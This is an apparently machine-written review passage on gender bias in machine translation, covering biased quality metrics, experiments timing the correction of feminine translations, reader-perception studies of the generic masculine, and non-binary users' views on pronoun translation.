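They did test another use of these metrics, generating many translations and keeping the one with the highest score. TowerInstruct produced 50 candidates for each sentence, again with gender left open. They compared how often the chosen translations matched the feminine and masculine references. A balance of 0 means the translations matched both equally often, and a negative balance means they matched the masculine references more often.

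| Method of choosing | Balance |
|---|---|
| Most probable next word at each step, no metric | −45.7 |
| COMETKiwi 22 | −46.8 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL | −43.5 |

Zaranis and colleagues conclude that a biased metric can amplify the masculine default, but the changes are small and go in opposite directions. COMETKiwi 23 XXL reduced the default even though it favoured masculine forms more strongly than COMETKiwi 22 in the earlier test. The candidates differ in much more than gender, so a metric's scores for two translations that differ only in gender don't predict which candidate it will rank first.

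A developer who chooses translations with one metric and evaluates them with a similar one may not notice the first metric's bias. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of a more general version of this problem. It said that the automatic ranking for WMT's 2025 competition might favour systems that use quality estimation to choose their output, and that a human evaluation would replace that ranking.

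*FairQE* also proposes a way to correct the bias. A language model rewrites each translation with other genders, and a metric such as COMETKiwi scores every version. If the scores differ, the final score gives more weight to a language model that has been told to check for gender bias:

final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × original score, where w = B / (1 + B).

When the source doesn't specify gender, B is five times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If the masculine version scores 0.84 and the feminine 0.80, B is 0.2 and the language model's score gets a weight of about 17%. Including the language model's score in this way raised COMETKiwi 22's average ratio of feminine to masculine scores across six languages from 0.985 to 0.994. The language model's score alone gave a ratio of 0.983, so replacing COMETKiwi with it would not have helped.

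### Which gender gaps hold up

Researchers found the masculine defaults in audits and in WinoMT by counting gendered forms, without relying on quality scores. For example, a biased quality metric can't have caused the default that Manna and colleagues measured.

Counting methods also have faults. MT-GenEval's accuracy rule checks only that a translation contains no word of the wrong gender. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports that even an empty translation gets full marks under this rule. Also requiring a word of the correct gender lowered average accuracy on the counterfactual pairs from 72.8% to 59.2%. But this stricter rule can fail a good translation that avoids gendered words.

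The gap of 9.6 BLEU points on MT-GenEval can't come from a learned preference for masculine forms either, since BLEU isn't a trained metric. The doubts about that gap concern wrong endings, synonyms and the reference translations.

Small gaps in neural scores need human checking. A difference of 1% or 2% between correct feminine and masculine translations falls within the range that Zaranis and colleagues found for human translations, so it may come entirely from the metric. When the source leaves gender open, even a 10% difference may have the same cause. Researchers can test for this by first scoring feminine and masculine human translations of the same sentences.

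A language model is a poor substitute for the human check. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models compared whole systems well, but reference-based metrics did better on individual segments.

### Whether a biased metric is itself a harm

Zaranis and colleagues link biased metrics to both representational and allocational harms. Filtering training data with a biased metric could make feminine forms rarer, and translation systems trained on that data could leave women with more to correct. Both harms come later, through the translation system.

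Under the 2020 survey's classification, the bias may already be a representational harm, because the metrics perform worse on sentences about women. Under the theory of Corvi and colleagues, it is at most a cause of one, because they require an output to bring a social group or hierarchy to someone's attention, and a score of 0.80 in a developer's files doesn't. The evidence that biased metrics cause harm is incomplete, since the filtering test stopped before training and the choice between candidates had little effect.

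A metric could do harm more directly if people saw its scores. Suppose an agency rates its translators automatically, and one who writes *la professoressa* for a professor of unstated gender scores lower than a colleague who writes *il professore*. Both might conclude that the feminine is worse Italian, which comes close to showing women in a less favourable light. If the agency also based pay on the scores, the first translator, whether a woman or a man, would lose money for using the feminine form.

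## Experiments on the extra work of correcting feminine translations

In 2024, Savoldi and colleagues timed 88 people as they corrected translations from Google Translate so that the people mentioned were either all women or all men. The feminine versions took about twice as long. This is the most direct evidence so far that machine translation can serve women worse, because the researchers measured people's work instead of inferring it from a quality score.

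### How the experiment worked

The experiment in *What the Harm?* simulated someone who needs a translation of a text about themselves, like the woman with her biography. Participants saw an English sentence, Google's translation and an instruction to use feminine or masculine forms for the people mentioned. They did light post-editing, fixing only what was essential, in Matecat, a free tool for translators that records the time spent on each sentence.

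Savoldi and colleagues used three sets of 250 English sentences. The first came from MT-GenEval's counterfactual pairs, which state the gender. The second came from MT-GenEval sentences that leave the gender open. The third came from MuST-SHE, a collection based on TED talks, and its sentences don't state the speaker's gender, as in "I immediately began to doubt myself". Professional translators edited Italian translations of all three sets, and Spanish and German translations of the second. A class of Italian secondary school students with upper-intermediate English also edited the Italian translations of the second set.

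Each person edited about 30 sentences, half into the feminine and half into the masculine, in varying order. Nobody edited the same translation twice, since they would have been faster the second time. When the English left the gender open, both versions started from the same Google translation, so a consistent difference in effort must come from gender. But in the counterfactual pairs, the English has "herself" in one version and "himself" in the other. Google translated each separately, so the difference in effort can also include unrelated mistakes that Google made in only one of them.

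Some of the Italian professionals were volunteers from the European Commission's translation service, and the others were paid. Both groups edited the same 125 sentences so that their results could be compared. The feminine versions took the volunteers 46 minutes longer than the masculine ones and the paid translators 40 minutes longer. Because these differences were similar, the researchers combined the two groups' results.

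Besides time, the researchers measured HTER, the number of edits relative to the length of the text:

HTER = 100 × (insertions + deletions + replacements + moves) / words in the corrected translation.

Correcting *sono nato a Mumbai* to *sono nata a Mumbai* replaces one word in four, which gives an HTER of 25. The score would be the same if the editor had to find a new word instead of changing one letter. *Translator2Vec* (2019), a study of how post-editors work, cites earlier research that found HTER a limited measure of mental effort and recommended editing time instead.

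### Time and edits

The table shows the total time for each set of 250 sentences and the HTER.

| Editors and sentences | Minutes, feminine | Minutes, masculine | Extra time | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine | Extra edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian, gender stated | 178 | 131 | 36% | 8.17 | 5.16 | 58% |
| Professionals, Italian, TED speakers | 153 | 87 | 76% | 8.07 | 3.16 | 155% |
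| Professionals, Italian, gender open | 158 | 57 | 178% | 16.51 | 5.47 | 202% |
| Professionals, Spanish, gender open | 133 | 73 | 81% | 14.88 | 5.76 | 158% |
| Professionals, German, gender open | 132 | 30 | 334% | 15.62 | 2.54 | 515% |
| Students, Italian, gender open | 128 | 29 | 330% | 13.18 | 1.79 | 636% |
| Average | 147 | 68 | 116% | 12.74 | 3.98 | 220% |

All the differences are statistically significant. The published table gives the German masculine HTER as 5.47, the same as the Italian value, but the table's average and percentage both imply 2.54.

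Google Translate did best when the English text stated the gender. Even then, the editors changed 142 of the 250 feminine translations but only 83 of the masculine ones. When MT-GenEval's English text did not state the gender, they changed at least 228 feminine translations in every set and at most 93 masculine ones, so most of the masculine translations needed no edits.

Savoldi and colleagues summarise the result as twice the time and four times the edits. The averages support the figure for time, but the figure for edits is too high, since the average of 12.74 is only 3.2 times 3.98. They may have averaged the six ratios, which gives 3.9 for edits, but the same method gives 2.7 for time. They also say that the professionals' open-gender Italian set required about four times the time and edits, but the table shows 2.8 times the time and three times the edits.

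The students' percentages are among the highest in the table, but the students did about as much extra work as the professionals. On the same Italian sentences, correcting the feminine versions took the students 99 minutes longer and the professionals 101. The extra HTER was 11.4 for the students and 11.0 for the professionals. The percentages differ because the students made few corrections unrelated to gender. For example, Google used the clumsy *supervisionando* in a sentence about a professor overseeing students' films. The professionals rephrased it, but the students changed only the gendered words.

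The Italian students were probably faster because they corrected less, so their results are useful as a nearly pure measure of the work that gender adds. Inexperience by itself probably doesn't explain their speed. In an eye-tracking study of translation from English into Spanish, Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) found no significant difference in editing time between 25 professionals and 27 students.

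On average, a feminine sentence took 19 seconds longer to correct than a masculine one. At that rate, a woman would spend about three minutes more than a man correcting a ten-sentence biography. The extra time is small for one person, but it recurs with every text and every user who needs feminine forms.

The percentages also leave out the time editors spent reading sentences they didn't change. On average, editors left 186 masculine translations unchanged and only 29 feminine ones. If each of those took ten seconds to read, the totals would be about 152 minutes for the feminine translations and 99 for the masculine, so feminine editing would take 53% longer instead of 116%. The ten seconds is only a guess, but any realistic reading time would reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

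### Who pays for the extra work

Someone who can't correct a translation may pay a professional to do it. Savoldi and colleagues estimated the price of correcting a text of 5,629 words, the average length of the three Italian sets. They assumed a normal translation rate of €0.09 per word and a published discount scheme for post-editing. Under the scheme, the customer pays 30% of the normal rate if the translation needs no edits, 35% for an HTER of up to 10 and 40% for an HTER between 10 and 20. The share continues to rise with HTER, reaching the full rate above 40.

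The professionals' average HTER in Italian was 4.60 for the masculine and 10.92 for the feminine, so the prices are

masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 35% ≈ €177.30,

feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 40% ≈ €202.63.

The difference of about €25, or 14%, exists only because 10.92 is just above the threshold of 10. If a customer ordered the three sets separately, the feminine version would cost about €19 more for the open-gender set, the only one with a feminine HTER above 10, and nothing extra for the other two.

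A price band can also hide extra work, because the customer pays the same for an HTER of 1 as for an HTER of 9. Pricing each sentence separately would show more of the difference between feminine and masculine translations. In the open-gender Italian set, the median HTER was 14.3 for feminine sentences and 0 for masculine ones, so a typical feminine sentence would cost a third more. Both pricing methods give only estimates, because no customers were billed in the experiment.

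Some agencies instead pay a fixed rate per word for post-editing. At a rate of 35%, both versions would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra work unpaid. Based on the Italian editing times, that fee would cover about 2 hours 43 minutes of feminine editing or 1 hour 32 minutes of masculine editing. The translator, who may be a woman or a man, would then bear the loss, not the woman in the text. Savoldi and colleagues add that underpaid translators might make fewer corrections than the text needs. Some of the masculine forms would then reach readers.

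### Whether BLEU predicts the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues tested whether BLEU scores could predict this extra work, which would make it unnecessary to time people. They scored each translation against feminine and masculine references and compared the difference in BLEU with the difference in effort. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time. A negative correlation is expected, because a lower feminine score should go with more feminine editing, but this one is weak. Differences in BLEU account for only 3% to 4% of the variation in extra effort. COMET did no better, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.17. By comparison, the two measures of effort had a correlation of 0.54 with each other.

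The results for individual sets vary. For edits, the correlation was −0.44 in Spanish but 0.18, in the wrong direction, for the Italian sentences that state the gender. The German figures are almost identical to those for that Italian set, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

Savoldi and colleagues conclude that existing automatic measures of gender bias may not reliably reflect the harm to users. Their correlations support this for single sentences, where BLEU scores are erratic. Suppose Google's translation has *è professore a contratto* ("is an adjunct professor") and both references have *è docente a contratto*, which can describe a woman or a man. To describe a woman, an editor has to change *professore* to *professoressa*, yet the translation gets the same BLEU score against both references.

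The effort figures are noisy too, because different people edited the two versions of each sentence. If a fast translator got the feminine version and a slow one got the masculine, the difference for that sentence would reflect their speeds as well as gender. These differences in speed largely cancel out over 250 sentences, so averages are a better test of BLEU than individual sentences. The table compares the averages for the professionals.

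| Sentences | BLEU gap | Extra HTER | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2.0 | 3.0 | 47 |
| Italian, TED speakers | 6.4 | 4.9 | 66 |
| Italian, gender open | 9.2 | 11.0 | 101 |
| Spanish, gender open | 11.0 | 9.1 | 59 |
| German, gender open | 10.2 | 13.1 | 102 |

Across these five sets, the BLEU gap (the masculine score minus the feminine one) has a correlation of 0.87 with the extra edits and 0.61 with the extra time. Five sets are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the average gap is related to users' work. The gap can't be converted into minutes, because Spanish had the largest gap, yet the Spanish translators needed much less extra time than the Italian or German ones did for the same kind of sentence.

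The 2.0-point gap for sentences that state the gender is also much smaller than the 9.0 to 9.2 points that Currey and colleagues found in 2022 for three commercial systems in Italian. Google may have been better than those systems, or the sample may have been easier. The 2.0-point gap still came with 47 minutes of extra work.

Savoldi and colleagues also point out that the automatic scores differ by much smaller percentages than the effort does. No BLEU or COMET score was more than about 25% lower for the feminine translations, whereas effort rose by up to 636%. Most of this contrast comes from the scales used. BLEU measures matching words, while HTER counts changes and starts near zero. In German, HTER rose from 2.54 to 15.62, an increase of 515%. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives a rough share of the text that needed no change, which fell from 97.5% to 84.4%, a drop of 13%.

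### How far the results apply

The size of the gap depends heavily on the text. Every sentence in the experiment mentions someone whose gender matters in the translation. For the TED sentences, the researchers also kept only those in which Google's output contained a gendered word. Biographies and CVs have many such sentences, but most texts have fewer. Savoldi and colleagues argue that in other texts the bias would simply be harder to detect. Users would also spend less extra time editing. If only one sentence in ten needed a gendered form, and the others took as long to edit as the average masculine sentence, feminine editing would take about 12% longer instead of 116%.

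The instructions may inflate the amount of work even for a biography. When the English left the gender open, editors had to make everyone in the sentence feminine. In the sentence about the professor, they changed *professore* to *professoressa*, but also *degli studenti* to *delle studentesse*, which made all the students women. A woman translating her own biography would need only the first change. In a 17-word sentence, replacing one word gives an HTER of 5.9 and replacing three gives 17.6, so the extra changes could move a text into a higher price band.

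It is unclear how many sentences mention other people in this way. The researchers had to correct 40 of the 250 Italian reference pairs because the originals hadn't changed everybody's gender, which suggests that the problem affects a minority of sentences.

All the translations came from Google Translate. Savoldi and colleagues left out language models such as ChatGPT because most people still used ordinary translators at the time, as their participants confirmed. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a language model. Manna and colleagues' tests of English sentences with "they" suggest that a smaller gap would remain, since training on instructions reduced the masculine default but didn't remove it. Savoldi and colleagues also gave editors only one translation to start from, so their experiment doesn't show how much extra work remains with systems that offer both a feminine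 and a masculine version.

The researchers tested only feminine and masculine forms. Neutral and non-binary forms have no agreed standard in Italian, Spanish or German, so people unfamiliar with them would need time to work out what to write. The researchers wanted to keep that effort separate from the effort caused by the translation system. Their reason is sound, but the experiment therefore gives no estimate of the extra work for non-binary users.

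Professional translators also differ from ordinary users. They know the target language well, and in this experiment they knew that they had to check gender. Savoldi and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because people with weaker language skills might have to look up forms in a dictionary. But such people might also overlook wrong endings, which would shorten their editing time and leave errors in the text.

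### Lost time and uncorrected mistakes

The experiment supports a claim of allocational harm for users who correct their translations fully. A person who needs feminine forms has to do more work to correct a translation of the same English sentence than a person who needs masculine ones. Savoldi and colleagues call this both a disparity in quality of service and an allocative harm, which fits their 2021 argument that a translator is itself a resource.

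The participants weren't editing texts about themselves, so a claim about female users still depends on the assumption that women need feminine forms more often than men do. Savoldi and colleagues note that anyone else who wants feminine forms can also face the extra work, including writers who use them for mixed groups.

The experiment provides much less evidence of representational harm. The number of corrections shows how often Google's output used masculine forms, and publishing that output unchanged would make women less visible. But the editors' task was to remove those forms, and no readers saw them. The researchers didn't ask anyone how it felt to be described as a man, or test whether masculine job titles change readers' beliefs.

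*Sesgos invisibles* (Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano, 2025) studied professional post-editors who, unlike the participants in *What the Harm?*, had no instructions about gender. The post-editors had to make three news texts from the European Medicines Agency good enough to publish in Spanish. One text mentions Emer Cooke, the agency's executive director. DeepL had translated her titles as the masculine *director ejecutivo* and *director*.

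Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano report that 30% of the participants left these titles unchanged, but they name only three such people out of 29 participants. The figures would fit if ten participants had received DeepL's version of this text, since the others edited a human translation or one that a professional had already corrected. The three people had little or no professional experience of post-editing and no formal training in it. The researchers suggest that seeing the masculine title first made it seem acceptable. With so few people, 30% is a very rough estimate, but these cases show that even editors aiming for publishable quality can miss the mistake.

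In the same text, DeepL translated "experts" as the masculine plural *expertos*, and none of the 29 participants changed it. This is less clearly a mistake, because traditional Spanish grammar allows the masculine for a mixed group. Guides to inclusive language recommend *especialistas*, which is the same for women and men. Whether *expertos* does harm depends on whether it makes readers think mainly of men, and a study of editing can't measure that.

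A study of editing time would have recorded no work on these titles, even though Cooke appeared as a man in the finished text. Studies should therefore report both the amount of editing and the number of mistakes that remain, because otherwise a careless editor would make the translation system look fairer.

### A later study of users

In the more recent *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had users judge whether a translation was good enough for their purpose. They recruited 174 English speakers, with similar numbers of women and men, to record requests such as booking a taxi or asking a pharmacist for medicine. One of four speech translation systems, all built on recent open models, translated each recording into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered questions about the translation, and someone fluent in both languages checked the answers. Finally, the person who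 made the request rated their satisfaction with the translation, trust in it and willingness to use it.

Only about half of the 1,738 translations received ratings that counted as usable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.87 for white Americans, 3.48 for Black Americans and 3.35 for Hindi speakers. The speakers, who didn't know Portuguese, had given higher ratings before they learned how well the other person had understood them. Ratings dropped most for Hindi speakers, by 0.40 points. People who can't read a translation may therefore trust it too much, and they can't correct it.

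Attanasio and colleagues also found that the share of correct answers predicted users' ratings much better than standard quality scores did. This supports measuring what people can do with a translation, but such a measure would miss most gender errors. If a woman's request comes out as *sou alérgico à penicilina* ("I am allergic to penicillin"), with a masculine ending, the pharmacist still knows which medicine to avoid.

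## What misrepresentation does to people, and what they say about it

Editing times measure the work of correcting a wrong gender, but not how the error affects readers or the person described. Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers to treat misrepresentation as a harm in its own right and to learn from the people it affects. Psychologists have tested what masculine words bring to mind, and a few translation researchers have asked non-binary people about their experiences and wishes.

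### What readers picture

A generic masculine covers mixed groups and people of unknown gender, but the same word can also mean men only. *Neutral is not fair enough* illustrates this ambiguity with a French sentence that uses *étudiants* (students) in both senses and means "I have 34 students in my class, only seven of whom are male."

*A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* describes French experiments in which people read about a group in the masculine, such as *musiciens* (musicians), and then had trouble accepting that someone's sister belonged to it. They had the same trouble when the researchers asked them to read the masculine as generic. These results count against a common defence of the generic masculine, which is that speakers read it as neutral.

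*Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures* offers an explanation. A masculine form always covers men but only sometimes women, so readers associate it more strongly with men. They could correct this impression by thinking about it, but seldom do unless the text would otherwise make no sense.

Researchers have studied the effect by asking people to complete sentences, write stories about fictitious characters or estimate how many women attended a congress, according to the review *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* adds eye-tracking and recordings of brain activity to these methods, and reports consistent results for German, French and Norwegian nouns. But *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* cites two experiments on masculine nouns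 and pronouns that found no effect, one by Cole and colleagues and one by Redl and colleagues.

Many of the older experiments were also small. In *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated a German experiment from 2001 that had only 90 participants. Twelve labs recruited people for what looked like a survey about media knowledge and asked them to name three politicians, three singers and three people from each of four other groups. The researchers randomly varied the wording of the request and counted the women in the answers. The table shows the results for 2,697 people.

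| Wording | Example | Women named, compared with the masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Politiker | |
| Neutral | three persons in the domain of politics | 19% more |
| Feminine and masculine pair | Politikerinnen und Politiker | 41% more |
| Gender star | Politiker\*innen | 56% more |
| Capital I | PolitikerInnen | About twice as many |

The original experiment compared the masculine with the pair and the capital I combined, and found a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. In the new data, the difference was 0.84. Much of that comes from the capital I, which had an effect of 1.37, compared with 0.51 for the pair. *PolitikerInnen* differs from the feminine plural by a single capital letter, so some participants may have thought the request was only for women. The result for the pair is therefore a safer estimate of what happens when a text mentions both women and men.

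On average, participants considered female and male singers about equally present in the media. Yet when the request was in the masculine, women made up less than a third of the singers named by male participants and about a third of those named by female participants, so the answers didn't simply reflect how many famous women there are. Political views and attitudes to gender-inclusive language made little difference to the results.

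The gap between the masculine and the neutral wording was fairly small, and two pilot studies had found hardly any difference. So the masculine wording reduces the number of women who come to mind, but explicitly mentioning women also raises it.

### Job interest and belonging

Brohmer and colleagues also describe earlier studies of how such wording affects people's plans. In one, female students in the United States read job advertisements with either masculine pronouns or inclusive language. They expected to feel less at home in the job, identified with it less and were less motivated to pursue it when the advertisement used masculine pronouns. In a study of primary school children, girls were less interested in stereotypically male jobs when the researchers used only the masculine job title, and the children thought women were less likely to succeed in those jobs.

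Another study found that male applicants seemed more suitable than female ones for high-status jobs when the advertisement used a masculine title, but not when it used both the masculine and feminine titles. Brohmer and colleagues also cite a study that conflicts with this one. They give no effect sizes for any of this work, and their own experiment didn't repeat it. The evidence that masculine forms affect which people come to mind is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they put women off jobs.

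### From human writing to machine translation

Researchers chose the wording that participants in these experiments read. A reader of the Spanish *expertos* sees the same word whether DeepL or a person wrote it, so its immediate effect should be similar. But many human translators would also have written *expertos*, so the machine translator adds to the harm only if it uses masculine forms where a person would not have.

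The experiments are less informative about mistakes like calling a particular woman *il professore*, because that masculine isn't generic and readers take her for a man. It's unknown whether reading about many such "men" changes what readers believe about professors, and having people name celebrities in response to a single request doesn't test lasting beliefs. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues cite research on masculine titles to explain why translation bias matters. The connection is plausible, but it is inferred from other kinds of text.

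### What non-binary people report

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI. The participants read definitions of representational and allocational harm, then tried software that finds names in a text, software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and Google Translate. They rated the severity of each harm from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives), and then ranked the three tasks by their worst realistic use. The averages below are calculated from the published percentages.

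| Task | Representational harm, average | Allocational harm, average | People who ranked it worst for representational harm | People who ranked it worst for allocational harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4 | 6 |
| Resolving pronouns | 3.4 | 3.3 | 6 | 4 |
| Translation | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8 | 7 |

Translation came out worst on every measure, but in the rankings the margins were only one or two people. All but two participants were white, and most lived in the United States. Dev and colleagues present the survey mainly as a test of its design.

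Participants objected that the neutral pronouns *hen* (Swedish) and *hän* (Finnish) often become "him" or "her" in English. Google Translate turned a French sentence about a woman marrying her wife into "she and his wife got married yesterday". One participant pointed out that *kathoey*, an accepted Thai word for trans people, is translated as "ladyboy", which the participant would find extremely offensive in English. A gender-accuracy score would not count that mistake, although "ladyboy" demeans people more directly than a wrong pronoun does.

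The allocational harms were mostly hypothetical, because the survey asked what could happen. In one example, a translated message uses masculine words for a non-binary patient, so a doctor might not ask about pregnancy before prescribing a medicine. Other respondents imagined a court or visa office relying on mistranslated evidence. These scenarios are still good reasons to test medical and legal translation.

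### How people want a translator to refer to them

Some non-binary people use newer English pronouns, such as "xe" or "ey", instead of "they". *What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested how Bing, DeepL and Google Translate handled such pronouns when translating from English into five languages. The systems copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged in roughly 58% of cases. When they translated the pronouns, they used a gendered one 56% of the time. One system turned "Olivia found eir ring" into German that means "Olivia found an Eir ring", as though Eir were a type of ring. Even with the ordinary "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatically correct.

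Lauscher and colleagues also asked people how a translator should treat their own or their friends' pronouns. They recruited participants mostly through LGBTQIA+ groups. The paper reports 44 participants in its results section but 49 in its introduction. Participants could choose more than one of four policies: avoiding pronouns, copying the original pronoun, using a matching pronoun in the other language, or listing several pronouns. Using a matching pronoun was the most popular choice, but there was no consensus.

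German speakers in the survey found several ways to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" while keeping Liam's gender open. Some repeated Liam's name or wrote *die Person* (the person). Others rearranged the sentence to avoid a pronoun or used the new pronoun *dey*.

Some participants used "they" in English but only a gendered pronoun, such as *er* (he), in their native language. A translator that kept "they" neutral in German would get these participants' pronouns wrong. Because a translator can't always work out the right translation from the source text alone, Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose, or using wording that avoids gender when users can't.

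Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues (2023) involved people earlier in the process. For *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation*, they held a three-day workshop in Austria with ten translators, six machine translation experts and five queer and non-binary people. The participants discussed problems, imagined an ideal system and rewrote profiles of characters like the Little Mermaid in gender-fair German. They replaced *Meerjungfrau* (mermaid), which contains the word for a young woman, with *Meerwesen* (sea being). A program that checks only grammatical endings could miss the gendered word inside *Meerjungfrau*.

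Twenty participants then voted on which kind of language they preferred. Ten chose inclusive language, which makes all genders visible, as in the gender star, and ten chose neutral language, which removes gender. Most participants attended as translators or technical experts, so the vote doesn't show what non-binary people want. But the arguments on each side explain why no single form satisfied everyone.

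The participants worried about outing people, or revealing a gender identity that someone has kept private. English "they" can refer to a non-binary person or to someone whose gender the writer doesn't know. If a translator always translated "they" with a special German form for non-binary people, it could out someone or wrongly label someone as non-binary. A neutral form avoids this but can lose information. For instance, the neutral *Lesens* (reader) looks like a German genitive and doesn't distinguish one reader from several.

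The group wanted users to choose a form for each text, and one participant summed up the problem as "one size fails all". Language models may make this easier. Savoldi and colleagues report promising results for neutral wording and new endings in Italian when they give models instructions and a few examples, although some models do much better than others.

### From languages without gendered pronouns into English

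Bengali speakers can refer to anyone without indicating gender, using *shey* or *o* for people in general and *teeni* for someone they respect. In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) tested how ChatGPT translates these pronouns. They put 50 common occupations into a Bengali sentence meaning "They are a [job]" and had ChatGPT translate each version into English on ten different days. With help from native speakers, they repeated the test once in five other languages.

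| Source language | "He" | "She" | "He/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

For the remaining four Bengali occupations, the pronoun changed between days. ChatGPT never used "they", which Ghosh and Caliskan consider the correct translation. These results show both a masculine default and stereotypes, as in earlier audits of Google Translate.

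Other sentences also mentioned what the person did before work. If the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT wrote "she" for every occupation, including doctor, for which it had written "he" in the simple sentences. An audit that varies only the job would miss this stereotype about housework.

When translating from English to Bengali, ChatGPT used the plural pronoun *tara* for "they" in "They are a doctor", and it made the same mistake for all 50 occupations on all ten days. Like Gemma2's *ils* in French, *tara* refers to a group instead of one person, even though Bengali has suitable singular pronouns.

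Ghosh and Caliskan also tested ten occupations whose Bengali names differ for women and men. ChatGPT chose the right noun every time, but it used *shey* for the women and the more respectful *teeni* for the men in the same jobs. These translations would score full marks on a test like WinoMT, yet they show women in a less favourable light, which is a plain case of representational harm. The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT from early 2023, so current models may behave differently.

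Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024) build on these results in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, a book chapter without new data. Bengali has roughly 300 million speakers but is still a low-resource language, meaning that little text is available for training. Ghosh and Chatterjee, both native speakers, attribute this partly to colonial rule and the spread of English.

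They argue that translation into English harms people in two ways. A Bengali text can describe a non-binary person correctly with an ordinary pronoun, but a translator that writes "he" or "she" erases that person's identity. The translator also imposes English gender categories on a language that doesn't need them, which they see as a continuation of colonial power. This second harm affects Bengali speakers as a group, whatever their gender, so comparisons between women and men can't measure it.

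The argument about erasure is convincing, especially since English has "they". The role of colonial history is harder to establish. Google Translate has produced similarly gendered translations from Finnish and Hungarian, and the 2023 test can't compare low-resource languages with better-supported ones because all six of its languages were low-resource. Scarce training text may still make the problem worse, since GPT-4's weakest results in MiTTenS were for Lingala.

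### Neutral wording and the visibility of women

Always using neutral wording would make women less visible. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) adopts a rule from earlier research that limits this problem: a translation should be neutral when the source leaves gender open and keep the gender when the source states it.

They checked whether 21 systems from WMT's 2024 competition follow this rule when translating from English into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. The test sentences contain adjectives such as "arrogant", which a translator can often make neutral without awkward phrasing. The Spanish *arrogante* is the same for women and men. The researchers compared sentences that reveal the person's gender with versions that don't. A system that follows the rule should use more neutral wording when the gender isn't revealed.

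When the person was "I" or "you", which left the gender open, no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than three percentage points. Most systems used more masculine forms instead. Singular "they" had a clearer effect, but only for five systems, each in one language and never in Spanish. Claude 3.5 had the largest increase, from 22% to 40% in Icelandic, mostly because it added alternative endings in brackets, which cover women and men but usually leave out non-binary people.

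The rule protects a woman whose biography says "she", but it doesn't settle how to translate "politicians" or "students". The literature review *Gender-Neutral Language Use in the Context of Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Kostikova, 2023) describes the options. German pairs such as *Studentinnen und Studenten* make women visible but leave out non-binary people. *Studierende* ("those studying") avoids gender and can include everyone, but it doesn't mention women specifically.

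In the German experiment by Brohmer and colleagues, participants named about 19% more women after a pair than after neutral wording. The gender star, which many writers use to include non-binary people, led them to name about 10% more women than the pair did. So wording meant to include non-binary people doesn't have to make women less visible. However, the researchers counted only women and men, so the experiment doesn't show whether the star makes anyone think of non-binary people. Critics find the star hard to read, and the experts at the Austrian workshop pointed out that some software treats an asterisk as a formatting command.

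Bengali has a similar conflict. According to Ghosh and Caliskan, more and more speakers use the basic form of a job title for non-binary people and for anyone whose gender they don't know. The basic form for a teacher is *shikkhok*, which is also the masculine form, while a female teacher is traditionally a *shikkhika*. If Bengali readers react to masculine forms as German readers do, the neutral title will still make them think of men more often than women.
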